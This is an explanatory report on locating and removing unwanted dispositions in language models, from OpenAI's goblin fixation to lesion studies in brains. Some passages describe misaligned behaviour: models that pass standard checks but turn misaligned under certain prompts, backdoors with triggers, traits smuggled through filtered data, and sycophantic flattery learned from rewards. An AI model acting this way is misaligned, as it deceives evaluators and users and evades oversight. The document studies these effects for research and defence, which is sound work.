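# Can a diffuse behavioural disposition be located in a neural network's weights and cut out?

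## What would it mean to find a disposition in a network and cut it out?

A large language model is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations with billions of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts these numbers until the model predicts text well. Besides grammar and facts, these models pick up habits that nobody asked for. One model flatters its users, another ends every answer with the same offer of help, and another mentions goblins when the question was about something else. A developer who notices such a habit usually wants to remove it without changing the rest of the model.

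Whether a disposition can be cut out of a network depends on how the network stores it. If it is stored in a part that someone can find, removing it might require only a small change. If it is spread over much of the network, or depends on parts that also do other work, removal may fail or damage useful abilities. Neurologists have asked a similar question about people for more than 150 years, mainly using evidence from brain damage, and have made many mistakes in trying to answer it.

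### Dispositions, facts and skills

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way across many unrelated situations. Philosophers like to use fragility as the example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), a glass's fragility concerns what would happen under certain conditions, whether or not those conditions ever arise, and the conditions are surprisingly hard to list. (Striking, surely. But twisting? Shaking?)

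A stored fact is much narrower than a disposition. The fact that Sidney Lumet directed *12 Angry Men* bears on a small set of questions, and a tester could write most of them down. A skill can be as broad as a disposition. Making verbs agree with their subjects ("the nurse is", "the nurses are") matters in nearly every sentence. But having more of a skill is better, which is often not true of a disposition. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) bases its method of measurement on this difference. Suppose a system can choose $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, or a 1% chance of $500. A very cautious system takes the $10 and a reckless one takes the chance of $500, and on average both earn less than a moderately cautious system that takes the chance of $30.

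Removing a disposition does not always mean reducing it to zero. Zero may be the right target for a habit of mentioning goblins, but a model with no tendency to agree would dispute correct statements too.

Verbal tics and thematic fixations are two kinds of unwanted habit. A verbal tic is a recurrent word or phrase that the answer's content does little to call for. A thematic fixation is a disposition to return to one subject or family of images whatever the question. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates tics from sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user without good grounds, because the two need different evidence. Counting phrases can reveal a tic, but detecting sycophancy requires comparing what the model endorsed with what the situation warranted.

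Models seem to have some dispositions of their own, even though they readily take on whatever character the prompt describes. *EigenBench* (2025) offers a rough measure of the two influences. It scored five models, each under five persona instructions, for how well their behaviour matched a set of values. The persona accounted for 79% of the variance in the scores, and the underlying model accounted for the other 21%, which is the part that persists when the prompt changes.

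### Weights, activations and the residual stream

Almost all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. Training sets a model's weights, which are numbers that then stay the same whatever text comes in. Activations are the numbers the model computes while processing a particular text.

*Scalpel and Brush* (Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a small network, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, which has 1.54 billion weights and 28 layers. For each token (a word or a piece of one), the network carries a list of 1,536 numbers called the residual stream. Each layer takes this list as input and adds a correction to it. Part of the correction comes from attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens. The rest comes from the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one token at a time through 8,960 neurons. Each neuron has its own fixed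 list of 1,536 numbers, which it adds to the stream, scaled by how active the neuron is on that token. After the last layer, the network turns the stream into a score for every possible next token.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a much smaller set of examples. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a common method that takes relatively little computation. It freezes each original weight matrix and trains a small adapter beside it, the product of a tall thin matrix and a short wide one. For a 1,536 by 1,536 matrix and an adapter of rank 8, this means training 24,576 numbers instead of about 2.4 million. The adapter can change the matrix's output along at most eight independent directions, which narrows the search for whatever the model learned from the fine-tuning.

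In this field, a direction is a vector of length 1 in the space of activations, so for the Qwen model it has 1,536 coordinates. The product v·h, found by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results, measures how far an activation h points along a direction v. Much research assumes that a concept or trait has its own direction. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) state this formally as the linear representation hypothesis, under which an activation is approximately a sum of directions, each scaled by how strongly its property applies to the text. They call such a property a feature.

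Researchers can use a direction in several ways. Steering adds it to the activations, or subtracts it, while the model runs, and leaves the weights unchanged. Ablation removes the contribution of a direction, or of a component such as a neuron, to see what changes. A weight edit alters the trained weights without ordinary retraining. These methods overlap a little. A neuron's output list is itself a direction (ignoring its length), so editing it, as Koltcov and colleagues point out, amounts to installing a steering vector that acts only when the neuron is active.

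### Four meanings of "localized"

When a paper reports that a trait is localized in some component, it may be making any of four claims:

1. The component is *readable*: its activations reveal whether the trait is in play.
2. It is *sufficient*: adding it produces the trait.
3. It is *necessary*: removing it stops the trait.
4. It is *separable*: removing it harms nothing else.

Evidence for one of these does not establish the next, and there are now good examples of this. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) re-examines a published finding about Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Earlier researchers had used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few active parts, and had found a part that is more active when a question names an unfamiliar film, song, city or basketball player. It separates unfamiliar names from familiar ones moderately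 well (0.745, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Steering with it raised the share of questions the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%.

This result is weaker evidence of a mechanism than it looks, because the steering sets the part far beyond any value it takes on ordinary text. When Che and Li set it to that extreme value only at the name, the model declined 12 percentage points more often. With a value near the top of the part's natural range, the change was 1.5 points, which is within the noise. An extreme value can apparently produce a behaviour by routes the network does not normally use. Sufficiency therefore has a weak form, in which some value produces the behaviour, and a strong form, in which a normal value does.

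Adding and removing a direction can also give opposite results. Che and Li paired questions about familiar and unfamiliar names and swapped only the value along one direction between them. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, moving the "unfamiliar" value into the familiar question reproduced 0.89 of the usual difference between the two in declining to answer, while the reverse swap removed only 0.07 of it. In Gemma, the figures were 0.27 and 0.61 respectively. The Llama direction is therefore nearly sufficient for the difference but hardly necessary, at least at the one layer and token they tested.

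Redundancy is a plausible reason. If a network carries the same information in several places, cutting one of them changes little. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports a case in which silencing any single unit barely altered the predictions, because training had distributed each feature over many units. It recommends ablating the direction the units share.

Even that may have no visible effect. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) extracted a direction for pain from 25 open models. The direction separated painful from non-painful sentences in all of them, and adding it made models express worthlessness and failure. Removing it changed essentially nothing in 24 of the 25. As they acknowledge, this is weaker evidence against the direction being necessary than it seems, because the models showed no distress before the removal.

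A better test starts from a behaviour that the model already shows. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) studied one in Llama 3.3 70B. Before the model had written a word, a simple classifier could predict from the residual stream, with 87% accuracy, which of two ways it would respond. Adding the corresponding direction raised the rate of one response from 0% to 86%, and ablating it cut that response's natural rate by more than half, while a random direction of the same size had no effect. The component was therefore readable and sufficient, but only partly necessary, because some of the behaviour survived its removal.

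Necessity alone is a limited finding. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) notes that the damage from removing a component does not identify what information it carries or why the network needs it. A component that supports all fluent writing would pass a test of necessity for flattery, because a model that produces gibberish cannot flatter anyone. Separability has to be on the list to rule out such cases.

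### Three conditions for excision

To excise a trait is a stronger thing than to stop it on a test. Three conditions seem reasonable:

1. The trait is absent in all contexts.
2. It does not return easily.
3. Other behaviour is intact.

The first is harder to establish than it looks. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on a set of recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. Training on narrow bad examples like these can cause broad bad behaviour, which is called emergent misalignment. The model looked fine on general questions. It gave no misaligned answers to "Hey I feel bored on a road trip", but when "road trip" was changed to "fishing trip", 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. In another experiment, they trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour. Those models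 also passed the standard questions, but misbehaved when the prompt asked for an answer formatted as code. These experiments changed the models' training rather than cutting anything out, but an edited model could fail in the same way.

A fragile glass in packing material will not break when struck, yet most people would say that it is still fragile. Philosophers say the packing *masks* the disposition, because it blocks the process that leads from the blow to the breakage (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) similarly argues that a language model's outputs under a sample of conditions do not uniquely identify the disposition behind them. No tester can try every context, so the strength of a claim that a disposition is absent depends on how thoroughly testers have searched for contexts where it appears.

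The second condition needs a baseline, because any network can relearn a trait with enough training. A fair one would be a similar model that never had the trait. If the edited model picks up the trait after ten examples and the baseline model needs a thousand, the edit probably didn't remove everything that produced it. Steering can't meet this condition because it doesn't change the weights, so the trait returns as soon as the steering stops.

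The third condition is the separability claim over again, and whether a cut can meet it depends partly on geometry.

### Removing a direction

To remove a direction v from an activation h, subtract the part of h that lies along it:

h′ = h − (v·h)v

For example, if v = (1, 0) and h = (3, 4), then v·h = 3 and h′ = (0, 4). This removes the component of h along v and leaves the component at right angles to v unchanged. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) removes several directions at once using h − QQᵀh, where the columns of Q are unit vectors at right angles to one another.

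However, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to regard zero as a neutral value when ablating whole components. The same worry applies to directions. If activations on ordinary text average 2 along v, then a value of 0 is unusual, and some of the resulting change may come from that unusual value. A common alternative is to substitute the average.

The same subtraction works on weights. A matrix W that writes to the residual stream turns some internal input z into an addition Wz. Replace W with

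W′ = (I − vvᵀ)W

where I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and vvᵀ picks out the part along v. Since v has length 1, vᵀW′ = vᵀW − vᵀW = 0, and so W′z has no component along v whatever z may be. If W has rows (2, 1) and (0, 3) and v is again (1, 0), then W′ has rows (0, 0) and (0, 3). The input (1, 1) used to add (3, 3) to the stream and now adds (0, 3).

Clearing one matrix stops only one source from writing along v. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) describes the stream as a running sum to which every layer adds twice, once from attention and once from the MLP. In the 28-layer Qwen model that makes 56 additions, plus the embedding, the initial vector for each token. The other 56 sources can therefore still write along v. Later parts of the network can also compensate for a cut. Che and Li cite earlier studies in which this happened after edits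 to attention layers and heads.

Removing a direction throughout a network can have a much larger effect than removing it in one place. Che and Li tested a direction that governs whether a model refuses instructions. Setting the component along it to zero at one layer and one token lowered the refusal rate by 5 percentage points, while ablating the direction at every layer and every token lowered it by 45.

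Tagliabue and colleagues permanently removed their pain direction by projecting it out of every matrix that writes to the residual stream (the embeddings, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs). They then confirmed that the component along that direction was zero at every layer during generation. This shows that the direction is gone, but the trait remains if the network can also express it along another direction.

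### Superposition: why directions overlap

Removing v would leave every other feature intact if they were all at right angles to it. But a space of 1,536 dimensions has room for only 1,536 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model very likely represents more features than that. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed in small artificial networks that when each feature is rarely active, training can produce a network that represents more features than it has dimensions, with some interference between them. In this arrangement, called superposition, some of the directions must overlap.

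In a two-dimensional example, an unwanted trait lies along v = (1, 0) and a useful feature along u = (0.6, 0.8). Both vectors have length 1, and their overlap is v·u = 0.6. Removing the v component turns u into (0, 0.8), which reduces its squared length by 36%, the square of the overlap. A later layer that reads along u now gets 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 instead of 1. The overlap also distorts measurements made before the cut, because a reading along v gives 0.6 when only u is active, as if the trait were more than half present.

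Most overlaps can be much smaller than that. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound of d(d − m)/m for the total squared overlap among d unit directions in m dimensions. For a stream of 1,536 dimensions with ten times as many features, the bound averages about 0.0006 per pair, so in the best case removing one direction takes away less than a tenth of one percent of a typical other feature's squared length. Removal does more damage to features that overlap more with the removed direction, and flattery presumably overlaps more with politeness than with organic chemistry.

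Kim and colleagues encountered this problem in practice when removing backdoors, which are behaviours that an attacker trains into a model and that appear only when the input contains a trigger. A single direction captured most of the backdoor, but it overlapped with the directions that govern refusal, and removing it alone made the model more willing to give harmful answers. They instead subtract along only the part of the backdoor direction that is at right angles to four refusal directions, and subtract enough to leave nothing along the backdoor direction itself. In the two-dimensional example, the same method turns u into (0, 1.25). The component along v is zero, and a layer that reads along u gets 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, as before. The method protects refusal because Kim and colleagues knew to look for it, but it does not protect features that overlap with the trait and that nobody has thought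 to list.

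## How does a fixation get into a model's weights?

Developers rarely find out where an unwanted habit came from, but OpenAI traced the goblin habit of its GPT-5 models through several releases and described the search in *Where the goblins came from* (2026).

### OpenAI's goblins

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI started checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem especially alarming at the time. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) lists some phrases users reported, including "sensible little goblin" and "because ovens are filthy little goblins."

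Goblin mentions increased more with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that they were concentrated in responses using ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, each with its own system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. The Nerdy prompt included instructions to use playful language and enjoy the world's strangeness. Nerdy produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The remaining third of mentions came from responses without the Nerdy prompt.

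The prompt could explain some whimsy, but not an increase from one release to the next. OpenAI suspected reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers, a reward signal scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The company used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, tending to score the creature versions higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. Even a slight preference can matter, because training applies it repeatedly.

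This didn't explain why goblins also appeared without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI tracked goblin mentions during training, both with and without the prompt, and found that they rose by nearly the same factor in both cases. (If mentions went from 5% to 20% of answers with the prompt, they might have gone from 0.1% to 0.4% without it.) The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, but the model uses the same weights under every prompt.

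OpenAI also describes a loop that can strengthen such a habit:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain the tic.
3. The model produces the tic more often.
4. Developers use the model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce the answers it is given.
5. The tic becomes more likely still.

When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons used in the same way, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. The habit was therefore closer to a fixation on a theme than to a tic about one word, and an edit aimed at "goblin" might well leave the mentions of other creatures in place.

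OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures, and filtered training data containing creature words, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. Employees testing it in Codex noticed the goblins immediately, so the company added an instruction never to mention the listed creatures, or any others, "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query." The programmer Willison (2026) quoted this line the day before OpenAI explained it, and Gizmodo's *Never Talk About Goblins* reported that the ban appeared more than once in the Codex instructions.

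OpenAI mentions no edit to the weights. It published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the creatures back. The instruction masks the disposition without removing it, as packing protects a glass that is still fragile.

Retiring Nerdy reduced goblin mentions in GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces a unicorn that GPT-5.5 drew in text characters for Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The drawing looks much more like a goblin than a unicorn, but that may only mean that the model draws badly. Evidence on later releases is thin. Wu and colleagues, whose review of verbal tics runs to 1 October 2026, found few comparable measurements of the newest models from any developer.

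OpenAI's explanation of how the habit spread is convincing, although OpenAI does not report the most direct test, training a second model without the faulty reward. The investigation provides much less evidence about where the habit is stored. Adding a fixed amount to a rare word's score multiplies its probability by nearly the same factor in every context, so a single general boost to creature words would produce the parallel rise seen with and without the Nerdy prompt. But thousands of small changes across many layers could add up to the same boost, so counting words in the model's output cannot show whether the boost comes from one change or many.

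### What counts as a tic

Word counts can mislead even about behaviour. A model that helps people write fantasy novels should mention goblins often. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend comparing a model's text with language that serves a similar purpose and audience, and they propose two measures. The first is incidence:

I = (responses that contain the pattern) / (all eligible responses)

The second counts only responses in which a human annotator judges at least one use unnecessary or inappropriate:

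U = (responses with an unwarranted use) / (all eligible responses)

Suppose 30 of 1,000 answers mention a goblin, and 24 of those mentions have nothing to do with the question. Then the mention rate I is 3% and the unrelated-mention rate U is 2.4%. For frogs, I might also be 3% while U is close to zero, which is roughly the distinction OpenAI drew when it ruled them out as a tic. If a new fantasy game became popular, I would rise and U might stay the same. OpenAI's 175% is a change in raw use, so it combines related and unrelated mentions. The concentration in Nerdy answers is better evidence of a tic, since OpenAI reasoned that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly.

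Wu and colleagues also recommend accounting for length when comparing answers, because longer answers give any pattern more chances to appear. They advise looking for candidate patterns in one sample and testing them in another, because any large sample contains some words that are frequent by chance. They also recommend recording the exact model version, since a provider can replace a model without changing its name.

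Rewards probably caused other tics besides the goblins. The review summarises work by Juzek and Ward (2024), who identified 21 words that language models overuse in scientific abstracts. Their comparisons between models pointed to preference training as a plausible cause. In preference training, the reward comes from people's choices between answers. Sharma and colleagues found that answers matching a user's stated view often get higher ratings, so training on those ratings could make a model sycophantic.

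### How far a habit spreads from the prompt that taught it

OpenAI observed a single training history. A controlled experiment needs many models that learn the same habit under different prompts, and Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran one in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, to include the word "Goblin" in answers to all kinds of questions, and repeated this under 15 system prompts. They did the same for three other behaviours, including sycophancy and cheating on coding tests, for a total of 120 trained models.

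For each model, they calculated the habit's narrowness, which is its rate under the training prompt minus its average rate under the other prompts. A model that mentions goblins in 90% of answers under its own prompt and 30% elsewhere has a narrowness of 60 percentage points. The goblin habit spread widely to other prompts when it was learned under "You are a helpful assistant", but with some other training prompts it stayed mostly confined to the prompt used in training.

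Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model has a default persona, the helpful assistant it plays without special instructions, and that this persona influences its behaviour under every other prompt. To test this, they averaged each model's activations over 10,000 web texts before training, once for each prompt, and measured how far each average pointed away from the default one. The further a prompt was from the default, the narrower the habit was after training, with a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

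They also changed the distance from the default directly. Before teaching any habit, they trained a model to respond under a playful prompt as it would with no prompt. Sycophancy learned afterwards spread much further, and its narrowness fell from 26.0 to 5.6. The goblin habit's narrowness fell only from 61.9 to 51.3, so distance from the default cannot fully explain how narrow a habit stays.

This fits OpenAI's account if the Nerdy persona was close to ChatGPT's default, but nobody outside the company can check whether it was. The training was also much cruder than OpenAI's, because every example contained a goblin, whereas OpenAI's reward only made goblin mentions more likely.

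In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues ran a trained model but replaced its residual stream, at one layer and a few tokens, with that of the untrained model. When the goblin habit was narrow, replacing it at the system prompt's tokens reduced the habit substantially, while replacing it at the tokens that open the assistant's reply did little. The helpful-assistant model showed the opposite pattern. The middle layers mattered most in both cases. The experiment shows which tokens and roughly which layers the habit depends on, but it doesn't identify a set of weights to remove, because a layer applies the same weights to every token.

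The same paper gives a reason to doubt that instructions can fully correct a trained behaviour. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to comply with harmful requests, and its compliance rate without a system prompt rose from 0% to 100%. A system prompt that demanded refusal reduced this to 26.2%. The original model never complied under the same prompt.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

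In OpenAI's loop, the fine-tuning data visibly contained goblins. But a trait can also pass from one model to another through data that never mentions it, which researchers call subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original method, from Cloud and colleagues (2025). The experimenters instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same model without the instruction, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes gives answers like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

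Part of the explanation is mathematical. Suppose that the student has weights θ and that the teacher, after training on cats, has θ + Δ. For small changes, the teacher's outputs on number prompts differ from the student's by JΔ, where the matrix J describes how those outputs respond to each weight. One small training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The product of this change with Δ is

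Δ·(ηJᵀJΔ) = η|JΔ|²

which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on any subject therefore never moves the student away from Δ, to a first approximation, and usually moves it closer. Cloud and colleagues proved a result of this kind. It depends on a shared starting point, because a model with different initial weights has a different J and the product could be negative.

This account covers teachers that acquired their trait through training. For teachers that only follow a prompt, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank and colleagues, 2026) gives a related one, summarised in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026). The prompt acts much like a steering vector, and the student learns a similar vector during fine-tuning. Schrodi and colleagues looked for the signal in the data and traced most of it to the rare positions where teachers with different traits would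 choose different numbers. Zur and colleagues found that some words and numbers are entangled, so raising the probability of "owl" also raises that of "087".

Researchers disagree about how often this happens. Nief and colleagues consider it a fragile by-product of LoRA adapters. In Qwen2.5-7B, a preference for cats transferred best with adapters of rank 8 and a preference for eagles with rank 64, while a preference for dolphins did not transfer at all. With full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, the effect disappeared. It also depended on the system prompt. A student trained with a rank-32 adapter on numbers from a teacher that preferred wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the system prompt used in training, and in 12.9% under an empty one.

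Calling the effect an artifact now looks too strong. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports it with full fine-tuning in Pythia-160M, a very small model. The paper also reports the effect between different models, though it was usually much weaker. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students developed a stronger preference than any control student, and the median gain among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the two had different initial weights and had seen their training data in a different order, 19% of students did, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

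Nief and colleagues come closer than anyone else discussed so far to finding where a new disposition is stored. Switching the adapters on only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt recovered most of the preference, while switching them on everywhere except at that word recovered very little. The effect was concentrated in the MLPs of the early layers, and at ranks below 64 a single direction in each adapter's change to the weights was enough to produce most of it. So at least one kind of disposition can be compact. But this one came from brief training on one narrow task, through adapters that can only make low-rank changes, and a habit that builds up over months of ordinary training may be much less compact.

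A compact trait can still be easy to miss. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, passed a preference for owls down three chains of ten models. Each model was a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on numbers from the one before. The first teachers named owls in every answer, their students in 55.6%, and the tenth generation in 21.1%. (They chose two of the three chains because their teachers produced plenty of usable numbers, so other chains might do worse.)

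With an empty system prompt, the tenth generation of students never mentioned owls in 180 answers, but their activations were shifted towards those of the teachers with the owl preference on every test question. Vo and colleagues added the direction that separated these students from the original model to the original model's activations. Under the same empty prompt, the original model then named owls in 18.9% of answers. The added vector was very large, about 93% of the normal length of the residual stream, but an equally large vector from a chain without the owl preference produced no mentions of owls.

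### Filtering by theme words

OpenAI removed examples containing creature words, which addresses the visible route into the weights. Subliminal learning suggests that some of the fixation could survive this filtering. Vo and colleagues' filter allowed only digits, spaces and simple punctuation, yet a preference for owls still got through ten times in a row.

Preventing a model from learning the word for a trait may not prevent it from acquiring the trait. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports an experiment that excluded the trait's own token from the training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. The trait still transferred, through changes in the probabilities of other tokens. Tang and colleagues trained a student on the teacher's probabilities for every next word, and found that removing 43 animal-name tokens from the loss sharply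 reduced the transfer of a preference for bears but did not end it. They also replaced a teacher's number sequences with random ones in which each number occurred as often as in the originals. Training on the random sequences preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in a second family, OLMo. When the signal is in how often the numbers occur, no individual example looks suspicious.

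None of these experiments involved goblins, and a preference for an animal is simpler than a taste for whimsical metaphors. But the conditions for transfer are probably good in OpenAI's loop if the answers train a later version of the same model. Ordinary prose may also transmit more than numbers do. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between different model families through filtered text. A filter for the word "goblin" would remove an answer that calls an oven a filthy little goblin but keep one that calls it a filthy little menace, which would teach much the same style.

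Adding more words to the filter also removes text in which the creature belongs, as the frog example shows. A developer could instead discard everything the affected model wrote. That would also block the hidden route, but it requires a record of which model wrote each example, and it removes many good answers along with those that mention goblins.

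## What does damage to a system show about where a function sits?

Knowing how a model acquired a habit does not tell a developer which weights produce it. The obvious way to find out is to disable parts of the model and see whether the habit disappears. Neurologists use the same reasoning with brain-injured patients and call it lesion-deficit mapping. If a patient with damage to one area (a lesion) has lost an ability (a deficit), they infer that the ability depends on that area. Scans of healthy brains cannot replace this evidence, because they show which areas are active during a task but not which ones the task needs.

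### Broca's patients

In 1861 the surgeon Paul Broca examined Leborgne, a 51-year-old patient in Paris who had been unable to speak for many years. Leborgne answered every question with "tan, tan", but Broca believed that he understood what people said to him. Leborgne died several days later, and the autopsy revealed damage on the surface of his left frontal lobe. A few months afterwards Broca found damage in roughly the same place in Lelong, an 84-year-old who could say only five words after a stroke. Broca concluded that speech depends on the third frontal convolution, a fold low on the side of the frontal lobe. The back part of that fold is now called Broca's area.

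Broca preserved both brains whole in alcohol for a Paris museum, so he never saw how deep the damage went. Dronkers, Plaisant and colleagues (2007), in *Paul Broca's historic cases*, scanned them with MRI. Leborgne's lesion extended deep into the left hemisphere, which was up to 50% narrower than the right. It had destroyed the insula, a region folded beneath the surface, and the whole length of the superior longitudinal fasciculus, a bundle of fibres that connects language regions at the back and front of the brain. Lelong's stroke had reached only the rearmost portion of what is now called Broca's area, but it had also damaged the fibre bundle. The two patients therefore shared damage to at least two structures, only one of which Broca could see.

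Dronkers and colleagues suspect that the fibres mattered, because damage confined to Broca's area usually disrupts speech for only a few weeks before the patient recovers. To test this, Gajardo-Vidal, Lorca-Puls and colleagues (2021, *Damage to Broca's area does not contribute to long-term speech production outcome*) asked 134 people who had had strokes in the left frontal lobe at least three months earlier to describe a picture aloud. Damage to the fibres just above the insula predicted poor speech, and damage to Broca's area added nothing to the prediction. It seems unlikely that the fibres matter only because they connect Broca's area to the rest of the brain, since patients with damaged fibres and a mostly intact Broca's area spoke worse than patients with the opposite pattern.

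Richardson, Fillmore and colleagues (2012), however, found that damage to the left inferior prefrontal cortex, which includes Broca's area, predicted speech impairment better than damage to the insula did. But their comparison was with the insula, so both findings could be right. Researchers agree that Broca's area is involved in speech, since it is active when people articulate words. It seems to be necessary for speech just after a stroke but not a few months later, so whether speech appears to need this area depends on when patients are tested.

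### Lashley's rats

Surgery on animals lets researchers choose where the damage goes, which they can't do with strokes. In the 1920s, the American psychologist Karl Lashley used it to look for the place where rats store what they have learned about a maze. His experiments used mazes of three levels of difficulty and six degrees of damage. According to W. W. Norton's *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate*, the amount of damage mattered a great deal, especially in the difficult mazes, while its location made little difference on the whole.

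Lashley derived two principles from this. Mass action holds that the loss depends on the amount of cortex removed, whatever its location. Equipotentiality holds that one area of cortex can take over the function of another. If a language model stored a disposition this way, a developer could weaken it only by damaging the model as a whole.

In *Mass Function and Equipotentiality*, Thomas (1970) reanalysed Lashley's figures for one maze. Lashley had trained each rat until it ran the maze ten times in a row without error, then had it relearn the maze to the same standard after a ten-day break. He then damaged part of its cortex, waited another ten days and had it relearn the maze again. Lashley reported that rats missing less than 10% of their cortex showed no significant loss, and that serious loss was rare below 15%. Thomas compared the errors in the two rounds of relearning, grouping the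 rats by the location of the damage as well as its size. The parieto-occipital region in the table is towards the back of the brain.

| Cortex removed | Location | Rats | Errors after surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5–4.9% | parieto-occipital | 5 | no significant change |
| 6.1–8.7% | mainly elsewhere | 5 | fewer |
| 9.7–11.0% | parieto-occipital | 5 | more |
| 11.6–14.9% | parieto-occipital | 5 | more |
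| 11.6–14.9% | parietal, with frontal or temporal | 4 | more |
| 11.6–14.9% | little or no parieto-occipital | 4 | no significant change |

The last three groups lost similar amounts of cortex, yet only the rats with parietal damage got worse. Some other rats lost as much as 31% of their cortex but made few errors, and their lesions had mostly spared the parietal region. Lashley had noticed this but thought it unimportant, because many rats lost the habit with that region intact. Thomas points out that the region could still matter more than others. However, the groups are tiny, and a non-significant result in four rats is weak evidence that the damage had no effect.

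A weaker version of mass action still holds. The size of the damage clearly matters within the parieto-occipital region, where removing 5% of the cortex had no visible effect and removing 10% did. No single spot seems to have been indispensable, since rats could lose the habit after damage in many different places. But this might reflect the task more than the brain. Running a difficult maze presumably takes sight, touch, smell, movement and memory, so damage in many places would impair the rat's performance even if each ability had its own location. A broad disposition in a language model could look diffuse for the same reason.

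### Double dissociation

Losing one ability while keeping another does not show that the two depend on different parts. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) gives the example of a person with a damaged knee who can walk but not run. Both activities use the knee, but running demands more of it.

Neuropsychologists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which one patient loses ability A and keeps B, while another loses B and keeps A. *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (Bullinaria, 2005) describes a famous pair of patients. K.T. could read every regular word and every invented word, but only 47% of irregular words, such as "pint", which does not rhyme with "mint". W.B. could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest invented ones. Many researchers took this to mean that the brain has two separate modules for reading aloud,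 one that looks up whole words and one that applies spelling rules.

The argument for the inference starts by assuming that both tasks depend on one resource, and that having more of it never makes a patient worse at either task. The patient with more of the resource left must then do at least as well as the other on both tasks. So if patient 1 is better at reading invented words and patient 2 is better at reading irregular ones, a single resource of this kind cannot explain the difference.

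A weaker pattern is easy to mistake for a double dissociation. Suppose one patient scores 80% on task A and 60% on task B, while another scores 20% and 40%. Each does better on a different task, but the first patient outscores the second on both. Mild and severe damage to a single resource could therefore produce these scores, if scores on task A fall faster than scores on task B as the resource shrinks.

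Even the strong pattern shows only that one quantity is not enough to explain the deficits, which does not establish that the system has separate modules. Bullinaria cites the visual cortex as a counterexample. Damage in different places blinds patients to different parts of the visual field, which produces double dissociations, but the cortex there is a continuous map with no natural boundaries.

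### Damaging a reading network

Artificial networks allow a direct test, because the experimenter knows how they work. In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, Plaut (1995) used a network that pronounced 40 written words by way of their meanings to explain another pair of patients. One patient had read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete words, and the other had read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete words. The network had no separate components for the two kinds of word, which differed only in that concrete words had more features of meaning.

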